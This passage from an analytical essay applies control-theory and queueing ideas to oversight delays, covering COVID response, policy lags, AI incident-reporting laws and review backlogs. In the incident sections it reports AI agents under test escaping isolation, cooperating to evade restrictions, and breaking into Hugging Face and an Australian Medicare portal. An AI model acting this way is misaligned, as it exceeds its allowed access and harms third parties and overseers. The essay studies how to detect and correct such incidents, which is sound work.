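When COVID-19 arrived, governments faced an unstable process with a long feedback delay. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before strong restrictions, with national averages from 2.2 to 4.3 days. A new measure typically took at least nine days to show an effect in the data, and cases could grow eightfold in that time. The British government's scientific advisers had been working with a doubling time of five to six days, which would have meant roughly threefold growth over nine days. They revised it after a meeting on 20 March 2020 at which Pellis and his co-authors presented their estimates. Pellis and colleagues also note that, with cases doubling every three days, doubling hospital capacity would have given hospitals only three more days.

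Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, asked whether a government could control the epidemic using daily case reports. He fitted a model to the outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom, where cases doubled every 2.5 to 3.4 days at first and every 4.3 to 5.8 days after early measures or changes in behavior. Reports lagged by 9 to 12 days, and he allowed another 2 to 4 days for deciding on restrictions and imposing them. Even at the slower growth rate, the total delay was 2.1 to 3.7 doubling times, which is too long for proportional correction in all four countries and exceeds the Middleton–Miller bound in China.

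Casella used a stricter condition for control that also tolerates uncertainty about the strength of the measures, requiring the delay to be less than 0.225 doubling times. By this standard, the body with a 30-day delay should not try to fine-tune anything that doubles in less than about 130 days. He concluded that letting the epidemic spread at a controlled pace would probably fail if each infected person infected more than 1.1 others on average. Halving the delay would raise this limit only to 1.2. Suppression, meaning a lockdown strong enough to make infections shrink, could still work because it needs no fine adjustment, but it had to start early. In his fitted model, active cases kept rising after lockdown began, reaching about eight times their level at the start of lockdown in Italy and ten times in France.

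van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They simulated 400 outbreaks in which each person initially infected between 1.04 and 5.18 others and the delay from infection to hospital admission ranged from 4 to 28 days. Their controller adjusted restrictions every two weeks according to the logarithm of hospital cases. After the end of June, infections stayed below 550 in every run. Under a fixed schedule of restrictions, 40 percent of runs exceeded 13,500.

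Most of the disagreement comes from whether errors are measured on a logarithmic or an absolute scale. Restrictions change the rate at which infections multiply. If y is the number of infections and r(u) is the growth rate under restrictions u, then y' = r(u)·y, and so (ln y)' = r(u). On a logarithmic scale, an error stays the same size when restrictions hold the growth rate at zero, as it does in the shower. For any delay, a gentle enough correction is then stable. Casella looked at absolute deviations from a path on which cases were growing, and those deviations grow with the cases. Absolute numbers do matter, because a hospital has a fixed number of beds, but his result doesn't show that feedback must fail around a steady, low number of infections.

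Delay is still harmful despite the logarithm. Van Heusden and colleagues found that a delay of 2 days rather than 14 reduced cumulative infections after an outbreak by 80 percent and required slightly milder restrictions. Updating restrictions only every four weeks caused oscillations. The researchers also assumed throughout that the strictest measures could stop the spread, which concerns the measures' strength rather than their timing.

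Other models show how a poor rule can lose this advantage. *Post-Lockdown Abatement of COVID-19 by Fast Periodic Switching* (2020) includes a simulation of a lockdown that starts when infections rise above 0.1 percent of the population and ends when they fall below it. With current data the rule contains the epidemic, but with data two weeks old it produces repeated waves that infect 3 to 5 percent of the population. The on-off agency in the earlier example overshot its target by b·τ. Here the logarithm of infections overshoots by that amount, so the number of infections overshoots by a factor of e^(bτ). *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) finds that another rule, which regulates the rate of infection, becomes unstable when the delay exceeds π/2 times the average infectious period. This limit is the same as the one for the shower, with the recovery rate in place of the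 gain.

### Which machine-speed harms grow this way

A harm grows by itself if each instance helps to cause further instances. A self-copying program does this directly. A fault can also spread this way if failing machines pass their load to others and overload them, or if AI agents copy a bad instruction from one another. Exploits can spread through people when each successful attack shows more attackers what to do. Such growth ends when there are no more vulnerable machines to infect or no new attackers to imitate the exploit, but by then most of the damage may be done.

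Many other harms merely accumulate. A faulty credit-scoring system that wrongly rejects ten applicants an hour will have rejected 720 after three days and 1,440 after six. The faulty system is no harder to correct on the sixth day, though more people need compensation. If ten machines are infected and the number doubles every 12 hours, there are 640 after three days, fewer than the rejected applicants, but about 41,000 after six. An early count may not distinguish the two cases. A better sign is whether the count rises by a similar amount each day or by a similar factor. (The doubling times published for AI capabilities are a separate matter, since they describe how fast new systems improve rather than how fast a fault spreads.)

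Whether a late response can work depends as much on the type of remedy as on the type of growth. A team cleaning machines by hand can clean only a limited number per hour, so an outbreak can permanently outgrow the team's capacity. Revoking a stolen credential that every copy of a program needs, or blocking the route by which the program spreads, acts on all copies at once. If such a measure is strong enough to make the growth rate negative, it can still work after a long delay, but it doesn't undo the damage already done.

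## Recognition, decision and implementation lags

So far the delay τ has been a single number. For a body that needs 30 days to correct an error, that number includes the time taken to notice the error, agree on a response, put it into effect and wait for it to work. Economists measure these stages separately because a government trying to smooth out booms and recessions, much like a bather with a slow pipe, sees the effects of its adjustments only after a delay.

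### Four lags and their sum

The *recognition lag* is the time from the start of a problem until those responsible know of it and understand it. A recession, for example, may be several months old before the statistics show it. The *decision lag* is the time those responsible then take to choose and authorize a response, and the *implementation lag* is the time from authorization until the response is fully in place. Economists call the three together the *inside lag* because they occur within the government. The *effect lag*, or outside lag, is the time the response then takes to change the economy. Milton Friedman drew similar distinctions in a 1948 essay, *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, to explain how a policy meant to stabilize the economy might destabilize it.

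The relative lengths of these lags depend on the policy instrument. A central bank can change its interest rate in an afternoon and then wait many months for the effect, while a parliament may take longer to pass a tax cut than the tax cut takes to have an effect.

If the stages follow one another, only their sum matters for stability. Each pure delay multiplies a wave's trip round the loop by e^(−iωτ), and multiplying exponentials adds the exponents:

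e^(−iωτ₁) · e^(−iωτ₂) · e^(−iωτ₃) · e^(−iωτ₄) = e^(−iω(τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃ + τ₄))

A day saved in one stage is therefore worth as much as a day saved in any other. (An effect that builds up gradually, like a sluggish heater's, is more forgiving.)

Suppose the body with the 30-day delay spends 18 days on recognition, 3 on the decision and 6 on implementation, and its measures take 3 days to work. If it halves its recognition lag, the total delay falls to 21 days, and the share of an error it can safely correct each day rises from at most 5.2 percent to at most 7.5 percent. If it halves its decision lag instead, the limit rises only to 5.5 percent. The difference is larger when the deviation grows by itself. Over the total delay, a deviation that doubles every 6 days grows 32-fold with the original lags, 27-fold if the decision lag is halved, and 11-fold if the recognition lag is halved.

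Each lag needs a different remedy, even though a day of delay counts the same in all of them. A committee that meets once a month needs to delegate authority or agree in advance on what it will do, because better monitoring won't help it decide sooner. Staff can shorten a long implementation lag by building and testing tools in advance, such as a switch that stops every copy of a program. An effect lag is often inherent in the instrument, in which case the overseer can shorten it only by choosing a different one.

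Overseers can also overlap the stages by halting a process before investigating it. Understanding the problem takes just as long, but the process can't continue in the meantime.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws and had meant to keep them isolated from the internet. OpenAI's August technical report gives enough dates, in universal time, to measure the lags.

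| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents gain unauthorized internet access; around this time an internal team sees some of this activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| July 4 | The agents' activity causes an outage |
| July 5–6 | Responders rebuild the affected service and close some of the openings |
| July 7 | Security tests resume |
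| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's systems, and within 13 hours hold administrator access |
| July 13 | The intrusion into Hugging Face ends |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins wider containment |
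| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one last version of the model |

The episode lasted 64 days, from the first unauthorized internet access to the last shutdown. How much of that time was recognition lag depends on when recognition ended. The most natural date is July 20, when OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Recognition could also be dated to June 27, when responders had traced suspicious activity to a security test and found that agents were exchanging messages and using an internal service to move through the network. In that case, the next three weeks would count as decision lag.

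| Lag | Recognition ends July 20 | Recognition ends June 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 55 days | 32 days |
| Decision | less than a day | 22 days |
| Implementation | 9 days | 10 days |
| Total | 64 days | 64 days |

Recognition is the largest lag on either count. The effect lag is close to zero, since a program that has stopped running does no further harm. OpenAI would have saved 9 days by shutting everything down as soon as it made the link, and 27 days by making the link in half the time.

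Under the definition, recognition did not end in late May, when the internal team saw the activity, because the team's observation did not lead those responsible to understand the problem. Even in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the agents' messages to one another or see their significance. Dating recognition to late May, and so treating almost the entire delay as a failure to decide, would still point to the right remedy. More sensors alone would have added little in May or June. The company already had the signals but lacked a reliable way to bring them together for someone with the authority to stop the runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* stressed these missed signals, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

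In the July outage, by comparison, the later stages were fast. Responders opened an incident at 19:50 on July 5 and had a rebuilt service online at 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. They removed the agents' access and blocked the openings they knew about. But they were repairing a compromised service and had not recognized that the agents were working together to get around their restrictions. The agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuild.

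The alert of July 19 came too late to help Hugging Face, where the intrusion had ended six days earlier. Nearly eight days had passed since the first command on Hugging Face's systems, more than 14 times as long as the agents had needed to gain administrator access. The response did help inside OpenAI, where other agents were still breaking into company systems on July 19. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert, before they knew of any connection with Hugging Face.

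To catch the intrusion between the first command and administrator access, OpenAI would have needed a total delay of less than 13 hours. Agents had regained internet access 88 hours before the first command, so a team that treated that access as an emergency could have taken three days to respond and still prevented the attack.

Accounts of the dates differ slightly. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, relies on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference and puts the company's first contact with Hugging Face on July 16 and its repairs on July 4. OpenAI's report dates the contact to July 17 and the repairs to July 5 and 6. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, which is correct if counted from the end of the intrusion, but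 it was nine days after the first command. The introduction to OpenAI's report dates the first containment to July 20, while its closing table shows responders stopping runs on the evening of July 19. The table also shows agents writing an unauthorized file as early as April 20, and counting from that date would add 36 days to the recognition lag.

None of these differences changes which lag was largest. A more serious weakness is that OpenAI is the only source for most of the recognition lag. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of July 7 to 13.

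OpenAI has since set much shorter limits. Its monitoring system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the teams on call for the most severe alerts can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On June 27, responders did not see the full significance of the activity and let the run continue. Under the new rule, the same uncertainty would lead them to stop it. The rule will also stop some harmless work, and if false alarms are common, staff may come under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.

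OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate knowing what the agents had done. The 30-minute limits start only once a monitor has flagged something, so they don't limit how long a problem can go unflagged.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents caused an earlier incident that went unnoticed for longer than the attack on Hugging Face. On June 19, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released.

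| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recognizes the incident | June 19 – August 12 | 54 days |
| OpenAI informs the agency that runs the portal | August 12 – September 10 | 29 days |
| The email waits in the agency's inbox | September 10 – 11 | 1.5 days |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | September 11 – 15 | 4 days |

(August 12 is the latest date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident, so it may have known for longer than 29 days. Other accounts give the access as June 18, which is the same moment in universal time. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from that date.)

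Two organizations went through these stages in sequence. OpenAI sent the email as part of implementing its response. For Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, all the time up to September 11 was recognition lag. The agency could not have shortened the 83 days before the email arrived, but it lost another day and a half because staff checked the inbox only once a day. After reading the message, staff took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw, agree on a response and disconnect the portal.

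The documents also show that nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of the breach. That delay matters for a national response, but it did not prolong the exposure, because the agency had taken the portal offline four days earlier. Shortening a stage speeds up a correction only if the correction has to wait for that stage.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the agency rated the impact as low. OpenAI also found no sign of continuing access, so the shutdown did not interrupt the agent, though it removed a vulnerability that others might have used.

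### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Several laws now set a time limit for telling the authorities about an AI incident.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a reporting limit of 72 hours.

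All of these clocks start when the developer learns of an incident. They limit the time between the developer learning of it and the authority learning of it, which was 29 days in the Medicare case, but not how long the developer takes to notice. If a 15-day clock had started on August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour clock would have required a report by August 15. Reports on those dates would still have reached Australia 69 or 57 days after the access happened.

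The deadlines would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the link and went public a day later, sooner than the 15-day and 72-hour limits require.

The definitions in these laws further limit what they cover. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach, as OpenAI and the agency describe it, involved none of these. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. An internal research model would not normally qualify.

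Starting the clock when a developer knows of an incident also gives more time to developers that investigate slowly. The version of the New York bill that legislators passed in June 2025 addressed this by also starting the clock when a developer learned facts that were enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Under such a rule, a regulator could ask whether the facts known on June 27 were already enough. Article 73 addresses the problem by letting providers send an incomplete first report and add to it later.

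Article 73 also limits the regulator's decision lag by requiring the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. For most serious incidents, up to 22 days can therefore pass between the provider becoming aware and the authority acting. That may be quick enough for a faulty medical device, but it is much longer than the 13 hours the agents at Hugging Face needed.

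Companies also set deadlines for themselves. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehavior by its models. Staff emails quoted by Information Age cite press reports of a limit of six business days for incidents that are ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a slower track, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company intends to publish a first notice of these as soon as possible. The cases outsiders most need to know about thus seem to be the ones with no fixed deadline.

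### The lags of lawmaking

Legislatures have the same lags, but longer. The European Commission had recognized a problem by April 2021 at the latest, when it proposed the AI Act. The decision lag lasted about 40 months, until August 2024. Implementation will take another 40 months for the high-risk systems covered from December 2027, and 48 months for those covered from August 2028. At least half of the delay therefore comes after lawmakers agreed on the text.

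Much of that half came from a later decision to postpone the requirements. Sheppard's *Healthy AI*, a law firm's review of 2025, still gives August 2026 as the general starting date for the high-risk requirements, with some deadlines as late as August 2027. The postponement added 16 months to the August 2026 date and 12 to the August 2027 one. Some delay after a law passes is useful, because firms need time to comply and standards bodies need time to write the technical standards for compliance, but the technology keeps changing in the meantime.

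The time the whole Act took is also a poor guide to how long each of its rules took. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and they began to apply in August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk duties, which were in the original proposal.

Australia is at an earlier stage. Its government learned of the Medicare breach in September 2026 and on November 10 accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Under the recommendations, officials would "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that there is no rule or starting date. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI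 agent breached government website* overstated how far the decision had progressed when it said AI companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

Until then, companies in Australia decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. But OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that, under a provision still being discussed, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This might counter the incentive to investigate slowly.

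### Acting early on poor information

Legal scholars call the gap between technology and law the *pacing problem*. Rules change in occasional large steps, while the technology they govern changes continuously. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, gave an extreme example when he announced the response to the Medicare breach. According to HeadTopics, he said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected security flaw, and that AI has cut this to about 10 hours. The figure comes from a politician and was reported without a source. If it is roughly right, a legislative procedure that takes as long as it did before is now about 2,000 times slower relative to the exploitation of flaws.

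Legislating earlier is difficult because of *Collingridge's dilemma*, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change its course cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it has become expensive and slow.

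A legislature that acts early shortens its recognition lag by relying on a forecast before the problem is clear. If the forecast is wrong, the correction can go in the wrong direction. Waiting improves the forecast but lengthens the delay.

If the harm grows by itself, the range of corrections that would work narrows as the delay lengthens, which gives some support for acting early. An overseer who acts early knows less about how strong her measures need to be, but she also needs to know less because the range is wider. Waiting helps only if her knowledge improves faster than the range narrows.

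The argument is weaker for harms that merely accumulate, because a regulator who expects to learn a lot in a year may reasonably wait. The model also assumes that the overseer knows which variable to correct, but lawmakers who wrote detailed rules for high-risk uses in 2021 could hardly have specified how to supervise agents that exchange messages across separate test runs.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices that they can correct quickly and cheaply once they discover a mistake, which does not always mean acting early. A legislature can, for example, pass a rule that expires unless lawmakers renew it. It can also grant a regulator a power in advance, before anyone knows exactly when it will be needed. That moves the decision lag to a time when nothing urgent is happening, though someone still has to recognize when to use the power.

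### Two published clocks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that AI developers publish two numbers for each new generation of their most advanced systems, which would make part of the pacing problem measurable. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access needs to review what the system can do, where people can no longer trust it and what remains unexplained. The reviewers define the scope before they start so that the review has an end. The proposal measures checking rather than understanding because the work of understanding a system may never end.

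Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the comparison between checking time and building time as a warning sign of *review debt*, meaning unresolved findings about one generation that a developer carries into the next. Checking need not be faster than building, and they don't treat equal times as a threshold for danger. They also want each developer to state in advance what reviewers must finish before the next major step, such as a new training run or a release. This rule determines when the pressure on checking, as shown by the two times, requires a pause.

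A single developer could start publishing both times now, without waiting for a law or for its competitors. But a developer that measures itself can start the building clock late, or narrow the review until it finishes on time. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect such gaming and want an outside supervisor to eventually run both clocks, with the raw logs and a separate time for each stage of building. They also warn that a review's length doesn't determine its quality, so neither time is proof that a system is safe.

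The clocks would have missed much of what went wrong in 2026. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a clock that stops when a system is ready for release might never have produced a number for it. The agents also did their damage during testing, before any review of a finished system could have begun.

The time from the first significant signal of a problem to an adequate assessment of it fits the incident better, and Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves suggest recording it. They put it at about two months in OpenAI's case, from the sightings in May to the understanding in July. Developers could publish this figure for every incident, whether or not the model involved was meant for release. It excludes the time before the first signal, so it would understate the recognition lag in a case like the Medicare breach, which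 OpenAI found only by reviewing old records.

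## Why review gets slower as machines produce more

Part of the recognition lag is the time a case waits for someone to look at it, which depends on how much other work has come in. A review team can keep the same staff, rules and diligence and still become slower just because the machines it checks produce more.

### Utilization and waiting time

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, starts from two rates. The *arrival rate* λ is the average number of cases that arrive per day. The *service rate* μ is the average number that the reviewers could finish per day if they never ran out of work. The ratio λ/μ is the *utilization*. When it is below 100 percent, it equals the share of time the reviewers are busy.

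*Little's law* connects the size of a backlog with the time that cases spend in it:

L = λ·W

L is the average number of cases in the system, whether waiting or under review, and W is the average time a case spends there. If ten cases arrive per day and each stays for three days, the system holds 30 cases on average. The law applies to almost any queue that doesn't keep growing, whatever order the reviewers work in.

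The simplest standard model has one reviewer, cases that arrive independently at random, and review times that vary widely around an average of 1/μ. A new case finds L others in the system on average. Each of them needs 1/μ, and so does the new case, so W = (L + 1)/μ. (The model assumes exponentially distributed review times, for which even a half-finished case needs another 1/μ on average.) Substituting λW for L gives

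W = 1/(μ − λ)

The delay therefore depends on spare capacity, μ − λ. A case takes twice as long as the review itself at 50 percent utilization, ten times as long at 90 percent, and twenty times as long at 95 percent. At 100 percent or more, the backlog grows without limit.

### How load can destabilize a loop

Suppose a company runs a fleet of AI agents, and a review team checks cases in which an agent may have broken its rules. The team handles one case at a time and can finish one a day. Each day, the company adjusts the agents' permissions to correct 20 percent of the error that the latest finished reviews show. The company then doubles the fleet, and the number of cases arriving per day rises from 0.45 to 0.9.

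| Cases per day | Average delay τ | kτ | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.8 days | 0.36 | smooth return |
| 0.8 | 5 days | 1 | swings that settle |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 2 | swings that grow |
| 0.95 | 20 days | 4 | swings that grow |
| 1 or more | no limit | – | – |

Doubling the output makes the delay 5.5 times as long. The loop follows the same equation as the shower, and it goes from a smooth return to growing swings even though nobody has changed the policy. It becomes unstable when utilization passes about 87 percent. With a ten-day delay, the company would have to correct less than 16 percent of the error per day to keep the loop stable, and less than 4 percent to avoid oscillation.

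The ten days are an average, but a backlog changes slowly when utilization is high, so cases that arrive around the same time wait about equally long. The delay then acts much like a fixed delay whose length changes gradually, and the loop may be stable in some months and unstable in others.

### Irregular arrivals

All the waiting in this model comes from irregular arrivals and review times. If cases arrived at exactly equal intervals and each review took exactly one day, no case would wait, even at 90 percent utilization. In practice, cases cluster and some reviews run long. A busy team has little spare time to clear the resulting backlog, and it can't recover the hours it spent idle before the cases arrived.

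A standard approximation by the mathematician John Kingman puts the average wait before a review starts at

(ρ/(1 − ρ)) · ((c_a² + c_s²)/2) · (1/μ)

where ρ is the utilization. The terms c_a and c_s measure how irregular the arrivals and the review times are, as the standard deviation divided by the average. Both equal 1 in the simple model. If c_a rises to 2, the wait at 90 percent utilization grows from 9 days to 22.5, with the same number of cases and the same reviewers.

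Automated tools can send reviewers a lot of work at once. On November 5, 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from a scanning service that Anthropic runs. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project had asked for the scan and that Anthropic rated 44 of the claims as low severity. If one person spent half a working day on each claim, the last answer would come after 22.5 working days and the average one after 11.5, even if nothing else arrived.

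### Code review at one company

Software companies usually have a colleague check each *pull request*, a proposed change to a program's code, before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90 percent of them as written by AI.

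Total volume grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

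Because the total grew so much, these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month but silently approved twice as many as before. (Silent approval isn't always careless, since a good small change may need no comment.)

Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, 90 percent of the pull requests that drew a human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first work on them. That time rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, but He and colleagues attribute the drop to pull requests that bypassed careful human review.

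Each AI-written change also took longer to review. The time from first human review to completion was about 20 percent longer than for other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. AI-written changes went through no more rounds of revision, although *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 percent more rounds. More work arrives and each piece takes longer, and both increase utilization.

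Two measures showed no clear drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by a disproportionate number of bug fixes. These measures miss defects that take a long time to surface. The company was also an unusually favorable case, with many new code repositories and no limit on spending for AI tools.

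### Two backlogs of vulnerability reports

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity and affected products to public records of software flaws. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the database's backlog began in February 2024, when the contract for its analysts lapsed. The original cause was therefore slower processing, although NIST's lawyers complained that a draft of the evaluation had ignored a surge of records that came with the rise of AI. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

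NIST promised to clear a backlog of about 13,000 records by the end of September 2024, which required processing 6,200 a month. It never processed more than 5,000 a month, and by the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000. Even at 5,000 a month, a record added to the end of the queue would have waited more than five months.

The inspector general expects over 60,000 new records in 2026, or more than 5,000 a month, and estimates that a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed about 5,300 a month in 2024. At that rate, new records would use at least 94 percent of the team's capacity, and clearing the old backlog with the rest would take at least seven and a half years.

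In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details to every software flaw submitted to its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) quotes the agency blaming a 263 percent increase in submissions between 2020 and 2025. NIST also stopped adding details to flaws from before March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. Later in April, the agency was still drafting a plan for managing the backlog.

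The curl project tried to reduce the number of incoming reports instead. It had paid rewards for vulnerability reports since 2019, but AI had made false reports easy to write. In January 2026, the project received seven reports within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. It ended the rewards on February 1 to remove the incentive to submit junk.

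Junk reports largely disappeared, though better AI tools may explain this as much as the lack of rewards does. The workload did not shrink. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes more and better reports from March onward. By late May, reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, according to a Stenberg post quoted by Willison (2026). In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says assessing one report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. A maintainer can quickly reject an obvious fabrication but has to work through a plausible claim.

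Since October 26, curl has asked researchers to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Only high and critical ones stay private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) calls the change a survival strategy and expects no decrease in reports for several months.

### Looking less carefully or looking at less

If a team can't add capacity or reduce arrivals, it can spend less time on each case or leave some cases out. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula that allows a comparison. Let s be the share of outputs that an AI system gets right unaided, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct in the outputs they check, and q the target share of correct outputs. Reviewers then have to check at least this share of all outputs:

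(q − s) / ((1 − s)·c)

In his illustration, the AI system gets 55 percent of outputs right, and reviewers catch 65 percent of the errors in the outputs they check. To reach a target of 80 percent correct, they have to check at least 85 percent of outputs. If output doubles and they check the same number as before, the share of correct outputs drops to 67.5 percent. It also drops to 67.5 percent if they keep checking 85 percent but rush and catch errors half as often. To reach the target with doubled output and no more reviews, the AI system would have to get 72 percent right.

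When reviewers rush and catch half as many errors, the recorded error rate halves even though the agents behave as before. An overseer who adjusts permissions until the recorded rate meets her target will therefore settle at a true error rate twice as high as she intended. She also corrects less for each actual error. This weaker correction can stop an overloaded review loop from oscillating, but it also gives her less control over the agents.

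By carefully checking a random sample of 400 outputs, a team can estimate an error rate to within about five percentage points, whether the machines produced ten thousand outputs or ten million. The team can check a new sample each day, so its feedback doesn't slow down as volume grows. But it corrects individual errors only in the sample, and 400 outputs have just a 4 percent chance of including a failure that happens once in 10,000.

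Triage helps with serious failures that reviewers can recognize early. Suppose a tenth of the cases in the earlier example are urgent and the team always reviews these next. At 90 percent utilization, urgent cases then take 2 days instead of 10, while the others take 10.9 days. Urgent cases move quickly even when total arrivals exceed capacity, as long as urgent cases alone don't fill it.

Sorting work by priority helps only if the sorting is quick and the team follows it. At curl, the team could quickly rate more than 90 percent of submissions in recent years below high severity. NIST had a priority process during its backlog, but the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that 34 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to exploit waited longer than one weekday.

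### Whether AI can speed up review enough

AI can also help the reviewers, and when they are near full load, a small increase in their speed greatly shortens the delay. If the team in the example finishes 1.1 cases a day instead of 1, its delay falls from 10 days to 5, which makes the loop stable again. To get back to the original 1.8 days after output has doubled, the team needs to work only 45 percent faster, if it remains as careful as before.

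In a survey of developers reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. The results did not show that this eliminates the problem of volume, and interviews suggested that high volume may lead reviewers to adopt AI. The tools also create work, since 89 percent checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid.

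AI may save little time on the judgments that delay the queue. Stenberg finds it great at discovering bugs but still weak at understanding their security context. Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability usually takes curl's maintainers longer than fixing it. The inspector general's staff tested a similar judgment by having pairs of specialists rate the severity of 69 flaws. The pairs agreed on the full rating for only eight, and a test with an AI model found about as much inconsistency. NIST has since stopped routinely rating flaws that already have a score, which saves time without automating the judgment.

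Human reviewers may also become worse at their job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention, and that long-term use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't measure how fast this happens in review teams. If they are right, reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors even while AI keeps the queue short.

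## What periodic audits miss

An auditor who visits once a year learns nothing about what happened between visits unless someone kept a record, whereas an overloaded review team still receives cases, though perhaps late. Infrequent audits delay feedback and can also give the auditor a false picture of how the system behaves.

### How often to look

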